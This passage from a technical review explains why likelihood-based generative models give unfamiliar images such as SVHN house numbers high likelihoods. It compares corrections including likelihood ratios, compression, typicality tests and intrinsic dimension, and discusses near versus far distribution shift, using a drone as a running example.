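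Images of a single constant colour received the highest likelihoods, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. If a model of the drone's camera images behaves in the same way, a uniformly grey frame from dense fog or a covered lens could receive a higher likelihood than an image of an ordinary street. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, was still looking for ways to reduce this problem in flows.

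### Smaller variance and lower entropy

Nalisnick and colleagues first looked at the two terms of the flow's likelihood separately. The latent term was slightly lower for house numbers, as detection requires, but the volume term was so much higher that the total likelihood was still higher. They then trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. House numbers still received a higher likelihood, so the volume term could not be the whole cause.

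Their explanation uses the average spread of the pixel values. Let *q* be the distribution of unfamiliar images and *p*\* that of the training images, and suppose both have the same mean *x*₀. Approximating the log-likelihood by a quadratic around *x*₀ gives the average advantage of the unfamiliar images:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2_{x_0} \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

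The matrices Σ are the covariances of the two sets of images. If the log-likelihood curves downwards around *x*₀, images that vary less stay closer to the peak and score higher. House numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 photographs. Summed over all pixel positions, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For the constant-volume Glow, the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever the network's weights, which would explain why averaging several models didn't help.

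The formula also explains the asymmetry, because CIFAR-10 photographs vary more than house numbers and so should get lower likelihoods from a model trained on house numbers. When Nalisnick and colleagues tested the idea by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces their variance, the likelihoods rose. But the formula relies on a crude quadratic approximation, and the calculation for particular datasets applies only to the constant-volume model.

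Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general account that doesn't need the quadratic. For a model *P_θ* and data from any distribution *Q* with the same support (the set of inputs with positive density), the average log-likelihood is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta) - H[Q]$$

The KL divergence *D*_KL measures how badly the model fits *Q*, and the entropy *H*[*Q*] measures how varied the data from *Q* are. A poor fit lowers the average log-likelihood of unfamiliar data, but if they are less varied than the training data, their lower entropy can raise it by more. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian that fits the training data perfectly, and the unfamiliar data have the same mean but half the variance. In each dimension, the poor fit lowers the unfamiliar data's average log-likelihood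 by 0.10 nats (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm) and the lower entropy raises it by 0.35, so it is 0.25 nats higher than the training data's. In 3,072 dimensions, the difference is 768 nats.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not test this explanation experimentally, and entropy is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, but the Glow results fit it. A model trained on house numbers needs 2.057 bits per dimension to encode them, and the CIFAR-10 model needs only 0.33 more. House numbers are simple enough to get a high likelihood even from a model trained on other images.

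### High density and low probability

A point can have a very high density even though samples almost never fall near it. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) illustrates this with independent trials that succeed 75% of the time, like tosses of a biased coin. In 100 tosses, the most likely single sequence is all heads, with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Any particular sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails is nearly a trillion times less likely. But there are about 2.4 × 10²³ such sequences, so the tosses produce exactly 75 heads about 9% of the time and almost never produce all heads.

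The typical set is the set where almost all samples fall. Formally, it contains the sequences of *n* independent draws whose average −log *p* is within a small distance *ε* of the entropy:

$$\left| -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i) - H(p) \right| \le \varepsilon$$

In many dimensions, the point of highest density can be far from almost every sample. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the log density is a constant minus ‖*z*‖²/2, so it is highest at the origin. A typical sample has ‖*z*‖² close to 3,072, which makes its log density about 1,536 nats lower. Yet almost every sample lies between 53 and 58 units from the origin. This is because the volume of a thin shell at radius *r* grows as *r* to the power 3,071, which outweighs the falling density until *r* is about √3072 ≈ 55.4. A detector that flags only low densities would therefore rank the origin as the least anomalous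 point.

According to what Zhang and colleagues call the typical set hypothesis, unfamiliar images can have a high density under the true distribution of the training data but lie outside its typical set. Choi and colleagues had suggested that something like this happens to house numbers, and later papers developed the idea. Diffusion models do have high-density regions outside the typical set. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images with the highest likelihoods and found cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, which the usual samplers don't produce and the training data didn't contain.

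The Gaussian picture fits actual flows only loosely. Choi and colleagues describe SVHN house numbers as landing closer to the origin than CIFAR-10 images, but Nalisnick and colleagues measured slightly lower latent densities for the house numbers, which would put them slightly farther away. In Choi and colleagues' Glow models, the average distances from the origin for images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and a collection of celebrity faces were between 42 and 54, so even the training images were not in the shell where the theory places them.

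Zhang and colleagues object that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary. If the all-heads sequence replaces one sequence of 75 heads in the coin's typical set, the set stays the same size and becomes slightly more probable. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore can't be the reason for calling all heads abnormal.

### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Suppose the drone's training data include square landing pads whose sides range uniformly from one to three metres. Every pad has the same density when measured by side length, but the smallest pads have three times the density of the largest when measured by area, because the same change in side length changes a large pad's area more than a small one's. A detector that uses area would therefore score the large pads as less familiar, even though the pads are the same.

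Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this into a general objection. An invertible change of coordinates *f* keeps all the information about an input but divides its density by the local stretching:

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

Whether an input is abnormal arguably shouldn't depend on how someone chose to record it. Yet if the density is positive everywhere, changing the coordinates can provably produce almost any ranking of the inputs by density. Some coordinates make the density uniform, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can tell any two inputs apart. Even a change of coordinates that preserves the overall distribution can swap the densities of one normal and one abnormal point.

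In one example, an image consists mostly of nearly black pixels, with a few white ones that a person would find odd. Spreading the black pixels over many shades lowers the density of each shade until it equals the density of white. A detector with a perfect model then accepts the white pixels and flags one dark shade of grey.

This shows that a perfect density model does not guarantee detection in any particular coordinates. It doesn't explain why the errors in pixel coordinates so consistently favour smooth and simple images.

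### What flows learn from pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the cause inside the network. The flows they studied consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the image, *x*_id, unchanged and uses it to shift and rescale the rest:

$$x_{\text{change}} \leftarrow \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\, e^{s(x_{\text{id}})}$$

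The values of *s* add up to the layer's volume term, so large values raise the likelihood. But they also magnify the expression in brackets, which moves the latent representation away from the origin and lowers the latent term. A large *s* therefore raises the likelihood on balance only if −*t* closely matches the pixels the layer is changing. This means the likelihood is high when the flow can accurately predict some of the pixels from the others.

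A common flow design splits an image's pixels into two parts that alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so the model can predict each pixel from its neighbours. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, whatever the picture shows. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained on images of clothing could predict the missing pixels of handwritten digits well, though its training data contained no digits. Large patches of one colour are especially easy to predict, which would account for the high likelihoods of house numbers and plain backgrounds.

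They then narrowed the networks that compute *s* and *t* so that these could no longer simply copy local detail. With this change, a flow trained on clothing gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits. It helped less with a flow trained on faces, which still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces. Flows can also separate two datasets easily if training explicitly raises the likelihood of one and lowers that of the other, so the networks have enough capacity to make the distinction, but they don't learn to make it from ordinary training.

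Kirichenko and colleagues show why the training objective allows a model to give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood. Given any bounded density, they can construct another that has the same value at every training image but an arbitrarily high value at any finite set of other images. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so which images outside the training set score highest depends on the network's design and how it learns.

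The paradox was weaker in flows trained on embeddings from an image classifier instead of on pixels. For flows trained on embeddings of faces or of house numbers, the AUROC was close to 1 on the other datasets. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers it was only 0.73, but the flow now usually gave the CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood. The embeddings still had 1,792 dimensions, so a large number of dimensions can't be the only cause of the failure. Flows trained on tables of measurements also ranked familiar data higher, a pattern that *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) takes as its starting point. A likelihood model of the drone's speed, tilt and battery level may therefore be more reliable than one of its camera images.

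### Small errors and thin regions

Zhang and colleagues attribute the paradox to estimation error, meaning that the model assigns house numbers a high density although the true distribution doesn't. A very small error is enough, so a model trained on CIFAR-10 can have this flaw and still generate good images without ever seeming to produce a house number.

Suppose there are a million possible training images, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible unfamiliar images that should have a probability of zero. If a model moves just over 1% of the probability from the first group to the second and spreads it evenly, each unfamiliar image becomes slightly more likely than each training image. The model still generates familiar images almost 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on them falls by only about 0.01 nats. With only 100 unfamiliar images, moving slightly more than 0.01% of the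 probability would be enough. Such an error would be very hard to notice in the generated images or in the model's average likelihood on held-out data.

Kamkari and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The local intrinsic dimension of an image is the number of independent directions in which it can vary while remaining the same kind of image. Simple images tend to have a lower local intrinsic dimension, so they occupy a thinner region of the space of all possible images. A model can put a very high density on a thin region without giving it much probability.

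They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions, far apart from each other. The familiar one is shaped like a flat disc, with standard deviations (*σ*, *σ*, *ε*), and the unfamiliar one like a needle, with standard deviations (*ε*, *σ*, *ε*). Let *σ* = 1 and *ε* = 0.001, and give the needle 1% of the total probability. The density at the centre of a Gaussian is inversely proportional to the product of its standard deviations, which is 0.001 for the disc and 0.000001 for the needle. Multiplying by the weights gives:

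$$\frac{p(\text{centre of needle})}{p(\text{centre of disc})} = \frac{0.01 / 0.000001}{0.99 / 0.001} \approx 10$$

The centre of the needle has ten times the density of the centre of the disc, but 99% of samples come from the disc. With a smaller *ε*, the needle could have an even higher density while containing far less than 1% of the probability.

This also explains why the paradox occurs in only one direction. A model trained on house numbers can't give CIFAR-10 photographs high likelihoods without also generating them, because the photographs vary in more directions and fill a thicker region. High density across that region would add up to a large probability. In Kamkari and colleagues' measurements on flows trained on clothing, handwritten digits had higher likelihoods but lower estimated dimensions than clothing, and the two measures together separated the datasets clearly.

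The mixture shows that such a density is possible, but not why a model would form a narrow peak around images it has never seen. To explain this, Kamkari and colleagues cite the finding that flows rely on correlations between nearby pixels, which images of house numbers share with the training images.

### Which explanations can be true together?

Researchers mainly disagree about whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 could also give house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. The typical set, entropy and coordinate arguments imply that it could, provided that the true distribution gives house numbers a positive density. Zhang and colleagues find a positive density implausible, because nobody would expect the process that produced CIFAR-10 to produce a house number, however many images it generated. If the true density is zero, it stays zero in any coordinates, and a perfect model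 would detect every house number. They acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption that the density is zero.

Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the pixels makes the density positive everywhere. This is correct, but with slight noise the density of house numbers would still be extremely small, not higher than that of the training images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem offer an explanation based on entropy, in which even a perfect model can fail. They still accept part of the opposing argument, that a perfect model would give house numbers an average log-likelihood of minus infinity if the supports really were separate. Real models don't, which suggests to them that poor fit may be part of the problem.

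Zhang and colleagues also argue that if the supports did overlap, a wrong model could detect unfamiliar data better than a perfect one, which they regard as a reason to doubt the typical set hypothesis. This can happen, but it is less strange than it sounds, because fitting the training data and separating them from other data are different tasks. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, the familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and the unfamiliar data follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The likelihood under the correct model has an AUROC of 0.85. A model wrongly centred at −5 fits the familiar data very badly but has an AUROC of 0.92, because its density falls steadily in the direction of the unfamiliar data.

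Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that the supports are probably separate, but they reject poor fit as the cause because models also give their own generated images lower likelihoods than some unfamiliar ones. This rules out the idea that the models simply fit the test images badly, but it doesn't rule out a small error in a thin region. In Zhang and colleagues' example with a million images, such an error also leads the model to assign most of its own generated images lower likelihoods than the unfamiliar ones. The two accounts are closer than either paper suggests, since placing high density in a thin region where the true distribution has none is itself an estimation error.

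Reliance on local pixel correlations fits with both, because it explains why the error occurs on smooth, simple images. The variance and entropy accounts describe much the same simplicity in statistical terms. Experiments that change the network favour these explanations over the typical set hypothesis alone. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the likelihood ranking of clothing and digit images by narrowing part of a flow while keeping the training data the same, so the reversal cannot have come from a change in the data's true distribution.

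## Which corrections make likelihood a usable novelty score?

A generative model can give an image a high likelihood just because the image is smooth and easy to predict. Most corrections are meant to cancel this advantage by comparing the likelihood with a second number computed from the same image. They work well on the cases that motivated them, such as detecting house numbers among CIFAR-10 photographs, but several do worse than plain likelihood on other data.

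### Why the ideal score is a ratio

Suppose an input comes either from the training distribution, with density *p*_in, or from some other distribution, with density *p*_out. Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is unfamiliar:

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{in} \mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{in})}$$

The last fraction is the same for every input, so only the ratio of densities affects the ranking. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same false-alarm rate. Li and colleagues add that the ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. The ratio would therefore rank the drone's landing pads the same way whether they were described by side length or by area.

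Nobody knows *p*_out. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao et al., 2024) treats likelihood-based scores as ratios that substitute another distribution for *p*_out. Plain likelihood is the special case in which that distribution is uniform.

Li and colleagues' one-dimensional example shows how much this assumption matters. With the familiar data centred on 0 and the unfamiliar data on 2, the log of the ratio is 2*x* − 2, so the best possible ranking is by *x*. The model wrongly centred on −5 produces almost exactly that ranking, so it detects unfamiliar data better than the correct model does. This advantage exists only because the wrong model's centre is shifted away from the unfamiliar data. If the unfamiliar data were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be about 0.08, while the correct model would do as well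 as before.

Better fit doesn't reliably improve detection in real models either. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on photographs of faces, and the flows that assigned higher likelihoods to faces weren't consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

Another option is to collect examples of unfamiliar data. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) estimates the ratio directly from the features of familiar data and example outliers, without modelling either density. The choice of outliers then determines the assumption about *p*_out.

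### Subtracting a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume that an input consists of a background part and a meaningful part, which are independent, so that their likelihoods multiply. They train a second model of the same design on corrupted copies of the training data, usually with 10% to 20% of the values replaced at random. The corruption destroys objects but leaves general statistics, such as how much of a picture is black. The score is:

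$$s_{\text{ratio}}(x) = \log p_{\text{background}}(x) - \log p(x)$$

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels. What remains is how much better the main model predicts the meaningful part.

In a PixelCNN++ model trained on pictures of clothing, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Handwritten digits have more black pixels than clothing, so they scored as familiar. Using the likelihood ratio instead raised the AUROC for detecting digits from 0.089 to 0.994. For detecting house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.930.

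Ren and colleagues developed the method for identifying bacteria from fragments of DNA. By the estimates they cite, 60% to 80% of sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has identified. They trained on ten classes discovered before 2011 and tested on 60 discovered after 2016. The likelihood of a fragment depended heavily on its proportion of the letters G and C, which is a poor indicator of whether the species is new. The ratio reduced this dependence and raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755, but it still misordered about a quarter of pairs of fragments from known and new classes.

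The method also needs the right amount of corruption. Ren and colleagues chose it using other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, though they found simulated data could be used instead. The method's results don't carry over reliably to other generative models. When Kamkari and colleagues applied the ratio to a flow, the AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 was 0.299. For a flow trained on house numbers and tested on faces, the ratio's AUROC was 0.099, while plain likelihood's was 0.996.

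### Subtracting the compressed length

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, replace the background model with an ordinary lossless image compressor, such as PNG. If *L(x)* is the length of the compressed image in bits, the score is:

$$s_{\text{complexity}}(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

Suppose a model encodes a smooth, unfamiliar image in 6,000 bits and a busy, familiar one in 10,000, while a general-purpose compressor uses 4,000 bits for the smooth image and 11,000 for the busy one. Plain likelihood ranks the smooth image as more familiar because the model encodes it in 4,000 fewer bits. Subtracting the compressor's bits from the model's gives corrected scores of 2,000 for the smooth image and −1,000 for the busy one, so the busy image now ranks as more familiar.

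This score is also a ratio, with the compressor in place of *p*_out, because a compressor that encodes an image in *L* bits corresponds to a model that gives the image a probability of 2^(−*L*). A score above zero means the compressor assigns the image a higher probability than the trained model does.

Compressed length explains most of the variation in likelihood. For models trained on CIFAR-10, Serrà and colleagues found correlations between the two of −0.90 to −0.96 across several datasets. Used alone as a novelty score, compressed length had an AUROC of 0.077 for house numbers, about as bad as the 0.083 for Glow's likelihood. In a more controlled test, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, which made the images simpler without giving them any content, and the likelihood rose at each step.

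With Glow and a compressor called FLIF, the correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950 and for traffic signs from 0.609 to 0.931. Using a larger Glow raised the figure for house numbers from 0.765 to 0.950. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, whose flows used plain likelihood. With a ratio score, a more accurate *p*_in should help if the stand-in for *p*_out is reasonable.

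The correction's performance also depends on the compressor. For a Glow model trained on clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF but 0.493 with JPEG2000. With PixelCNN++, the correction barely raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100, from 0.526 to 0.535, where the photographs are about as complex as CIFAR-10's. It made detection slightly worse on a small version of ImageNet.

The correction can make detection worse when the unfamiliar images are more complex than the familiar ones. Suppose a model trained on digits needs 3,000 bits to encode a digit and 12,000 to encode a photograph, while the compressor needs 3,200 and 12,500. Plain likelihood separates the two by 9,000 bits. Subtracting the compressor's bits from the model's gives −200 for the digit and −500 for the photograph, so the photograph looks more familiar than the digit. Kamkari and colleagues saw a loss of this kind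 in a flow trained on house numbers, where the correction lowered AUROC on faces from 0.996 to 0.639.

### Flagging likelihoods that are too high

The typicality test needs no second model. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, measure how far the average surprise of *M* inputs lies from its usual value:

$$s_{\text{typical}}(x_1,\dots,x_M) = \left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{H} \right|$$

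Here *Ĥ* is the average of −log *p* over the training data, an estimate of the model's entropy. A CIFAR-10 model assigns unusually high likelihood to images of house numbers, so the test flags them, whereas plain likelihood would score them as normal. The threshold comes from repeatedly drawing groups of *M* inputs from held-out normal data.

With a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every group of ten. But a drone usually has to test one image at a time, which is harder. Serrà and colleagues tried the test with *M* = 1 on a CIFAR-10 Glow and got an AUROC of 0.845 for house numbers but 0.458 for faces. The faces tended to have slightly low likelihoods, so plain likelihood did better on them, at 0.621.

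More images don't help if the likelihoods match. Under a Glow trained on faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR photographs peaked at almost the same value, and the photographs were closer to *Ĥ* than held-out faces were. No threshold on this score could flag the photographs without also flagging the faces.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, give an example of what a single average can miss. Take two numbers whose squares add up to 2, and repeat them until they fill a long list. The average square is exactly 1, as for typical draws from a standard Gaussian, so the list passes the typicality test even though it is obviously not random. Their alternative looks for such patterns. They predict each colour value from the earlier ones, take the prediction errors, and measure how strongly errors a distance *l* apart are correlated:

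$$Q(x) = d\sum_{l} \hat{\rho}_l^{\,2}$$

where *d* is the number of values and *ρ̂_l* is the estimated correlation. Errors on familiar images should be uncorrelated, which keeps *Q* small. For a model trained on the small version of ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.55 for typicality and 0.39 for a compressor ratio.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simple Gaussian model that captures only linear correlations between pixels. For house numbers against CIFAR-10, the model's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02, but its correlation test had an AUROC of 0.95. If a linear model can do this well, success on this benchmark is little evidence that a corrected score responds to what an image shows.

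### Pairing likelihood with local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues turn their account of thin, high-density regions into a detector, which raises an alarm if either of two numbers is too low:

$$\log p(x) < \psi_L \quad \text{or} \quad \text{LID}(x) < \psi_{\text{LID}}$$

LID is the image's local intrinsic dimension under the model. In a flow, it is the number of directions in which a small change to the latent representation noticeably changes the image. For a diffusion model, Kamkari and colleagues add a little noise to the image many times and observe the directions in which the model would move it back. Those directions lead towards the thin region, so LID is the number of remaining dimensions, which lie within it. Both estimates need a cut-off for what counts as a noticeable change, which the researchers set using only the training data.

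The AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 rose from 0.063 to 0.936 with a flow and from 0.064 to 0.944 with a diffusion model. Unlike the two subtractions, this rule kept the good results of plain likelihood on the reversed pairs, because a low likelihood still triggers an alarm by itself. It did much worse on faces against CIFAR-10, where the flow's AUROC was 0.655.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because, for each false-alarm rate, Kamkari and colleagues use the best detection rate that any pair of thresholds achieves. An engineer has to choose one pair without seeing the unfamiliar data. The method also needs a lot of computation for a small aircraft, since the flow version analyses a 3,072-by-3,072 matrix for every CIFAR-10-sized image.

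### Adding noise to raise the entropy

A method for flows from February 2026 changes the image instead of the score. Unfamiliar data with low entropy get high likelihoods, so Kim adds noise, and adds more of it to images that look less like the training data:

$$x' = x + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ (1-\lambda)^2\alpha^2 I\big)$$

The constant *α* sets the overall strength of the noise. The similarity *λ* is the highest cosine similarity between the image's features and those of any training image, using features from a separate network pre-trained on ImageNet. The flow then computes the likelihood of the noisy image *x'*. Noise raises entropy, so this should lower the average likelihood of unfamiliar images more than that of familiar ones.

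Kim compared this method with most of the others on a single flow design. Each column of the table gives the training data first and the unfamiliar data second.

| Score (AUROC) | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / faces | Faces / CIFAR-10 | Digits / clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.582 | 0.979 |
| Compressed length | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.574 | 0.341 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.608 | 0.969 |
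| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.183 | 0.087 |
| Scaled noise | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similarity *λ* alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the older corrections fix the failure in the first column, but each does worse than plain likelihood in at least one other. Scaled noise does well in every column, but on these data the flow adds nothing to the similarity score that controls the noise. That score also does well in every column without a flow, and when Kim discarded the image and gave the flow only the scaled noise, the AUROC in the first column was still 0.994.

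Kim replaced the real similarities with random ones that separated the datasets only moderately, to show that the flow can contribute. With a flow trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, the random similarities alone had an AUROC of 0.76, and the full method had 0.82. However, plain likelihood reaches 0.997 on that pair, so the poorly controlled noise in the random similarities hid most of what the flow could detect.

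### Diffusion models and language models

Diffusion models have the same problem. Li and colleagues found that the denoising loss of a modern one, the Diffusion Transformer, could not detect unfamiliar images. *SCOPED* (Barkley and Culbertson, 2025) instead uses the squared length of the gradient of the log density and the trace of that gradient's Jacobian, which measures curvature. A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions shows why the two are useful together. The trace is −3,072 everywhere, while the squared length is about 3,072 for a typical sample and zero at the origin, so the two nearly cancel for typical samples but not at the origin, where density is highest. The SCOPED score needs about a tenth as many passes through the network as earlier diffusion methods, and it also identified shifts in robotic control data.

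Some robotics work uses likelihood without correction. In *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (2025), a robot hand samples several trajectories from its current state, averages their estimated likelihoods under a diffusion model, and starts a recovery movement if the average is too low. A trajectory has far fewer dimensions than an image, so the bias towards simple inputs may matter less, although a trajectory in which the hand barely moves could get a misleadingly high likelihood, as a blank image can. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses the error of a single denoising step as a novelty score for agents that learn from logged data.

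*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) gives a more encouraging result about model quality than Li and colleagues do. It uses a diffusion model to estimate the joint likelihood of an input and another network's prediction from it. This likelihood tracked the size of the prediction error more closely as the diffusion model's training increased from 100 to 500 epochs. The method differs from scoring the input alone, because an ordinary input with an implausible prediction can get a low likelihood.

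With language models, the ratio often costs nothing extra to train. Developers commonly start from a general base model and fine-tune it on a specialised collection of text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues divide the base model's likelihood by the fine-tuned model's:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

The base model represents human language in general, which is a far more realistic guess about unfamiliar text than a uniform distribution over character strings. With newsgroup posts as the familiar text and sentences from film reviews as the unfamiliar text, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 0.008 for plain likelihood and 1.000 for the ratio. Text length probably explains much of the failure of plain likelihood, since a short sentence has fewer words to predict and so tends to get a higher total likelihood.

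Short questions contain too little text for the ratio to work well, so Zhang and colleagues also have the fine-tuned model answer the question and include its answer in the score. When one model fine-tuned on mathematics problems was asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated that 60% of 50 states is 30 and answered 30. Such an answer is much easier to recognise as out of place than the question.

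### Are they better than feature-based scores?

On text, a feature-based score does just as well. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) measures distances between the features of a pre-trained language model without fine-tuning, and also got an AUROC of 1.000 on the same newsgroup test.

On images, feature-based scores usually do better than corrected likelihoods. For telling house numbers from CIFAR-10, Serrà and colleagues list published AUROCs of 0.991 for the Mahalanobis score, 0.966 for ODIN, 0.950 for their own correction and 0.912 for the background ratio, although the first two use class labels. In Kim's comparison, scaled noise matched or beat a nearest-neighbour distance in the same pre-trained features on seven of ten dataset pairs. But nearest neighbours did noticeably better on pairs where the unfamiliar images were the simpler ones, which is the problem the noise was meant to solve.

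The main exception is DNA. On Ren and colleagues' bacteria, the likelihood ratio reached 0.755 and an average over 20 classifiers reached 0.695, while the Mahalanobis score fell to 0.525, close to chance. The known and new bacteria were closely related, and the features did not come from a large pre-trained network. General-purpose image features exist for the drone's camera, so a nearest-neighbour distance is the better starting point there. A likelihood ratio is more attractive for a sensor without such features, like a microphone recording the motors.

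## Which kinds of shift are easy to detect, and which are hard?

Almost every score described so far detects some kinds of unfamiliar input well and others badly. How well it does depends largely on the size of the shift and on whether the shift affects what the input means or only how it looks.

Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far OOD inputs plainly don't. For a drone trained over one city, a street in the next town is near OOD and the inside of a warehouse is far OOD. For a controller that reads only speed and tilt, flying slightly faster than on any training flight is near OOD and tumbling upside down is far OOD.

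In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs *P(x)* changes but the right answer for each input, *P(y|x)*, stays the same. A semantic shift introduces labels *y* that had zero probability in training, such as a new class of object. For a policy, *y* is the right action. Dusk is a covariate shift for the drone, because its images look different but the right steering doesn't change. A new marking that closes a landing pad is closer to a semantic shift, because it changes what the scene means and what the drone should do. A worn propeller fits neither description, because the images look the same but the right command changes.

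The line between semantic and covariate shift depends on what the model has learned. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles, which may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat could then count as a new class (semantic shift) or as an unusual-looking animal (covariate shift). Policies often group their inputs even more coarsely. The drone, for example, may steer around many kinds of object in the same way.

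The distinction between near and far shifts also overlaps with the one between changes in class and changes in appearance. According to *COOkeD* (2025), the near OOD sets in common image tests differ from the training data only in their classes, while the far sets also differ in appearance. When a detector does well on a far set, we therefore can't tell whether it detected the change in class or the change in appearance.

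### Measuring nearness

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that near inputs matter more in practice, because a diagnostic system will often meet patients with unusual combinations of diseases and seldom a completely broken sensor. (A drone's lens can fog over on any flight, so the balance may differ there.) They propose to measure nearness by how easily a classifier confuses the two groups, even after training on both. They train five classifiers on the familiar and unfamiliar classes together, then compute the confusion log probability on held-out unfamiliar images *D*:

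$$\text{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{k \in C_{\text{in}}} c_k(x)\right)$$

Here *c_k(x)* is the average probability that the five classifiers give to class *k*, and *C*_in is the set of familiar classes. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the value for house-number classes lies between −12.1 and −7.6, so the classifiers give CIFAR-10's classes a total probability of only about 0.05% even for the most confusable class. For CIFAR-100's classes, the value lies between −7.4 and −0.8, which corresponds to a total probability of up to 45%. Leopards are near CIFAR-10 because it contains cats and dogs, while oranges are far from it. The measure is asymmetric. It can be used to rate the difficulty of a test, but not to help a drone in flight, because it needs labelled examples of the unfamiliar classes.

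Winkens and colleagues also trained a detector with a contrastive loss, which pulls altered copies of one image together and pushes different images apart, even within a class. This makes the network keep details that classification alone doesn't need. Combined with softened training labels, the loss raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers with a network trained on CIFAR-10 from 0.967 to 0.995. For CIFAR-10 images and a network trained on CIFAR-100, which are more alike, the AUROC rose from 0.639 to 0.783. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 still couldn't distinguish new classes such as buses and pickup trucks from the cars and trucks it was trained on.

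Larger tests show a similar gap. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 methods, including these scores on an ImageNet classifier:

| Score (AUROC) | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.864 |

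ASH, which removes most of a network's feature activations and adjusts the rest, beat the softmax baseline by more than ten points on far images but only two on near ones. This comparison is somewhat circular, because the benchmark's designers labelled datasets near or far according to how hard detectors found them. They did this because ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for an obvious split by meaning.

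### Subtracting what all classes share

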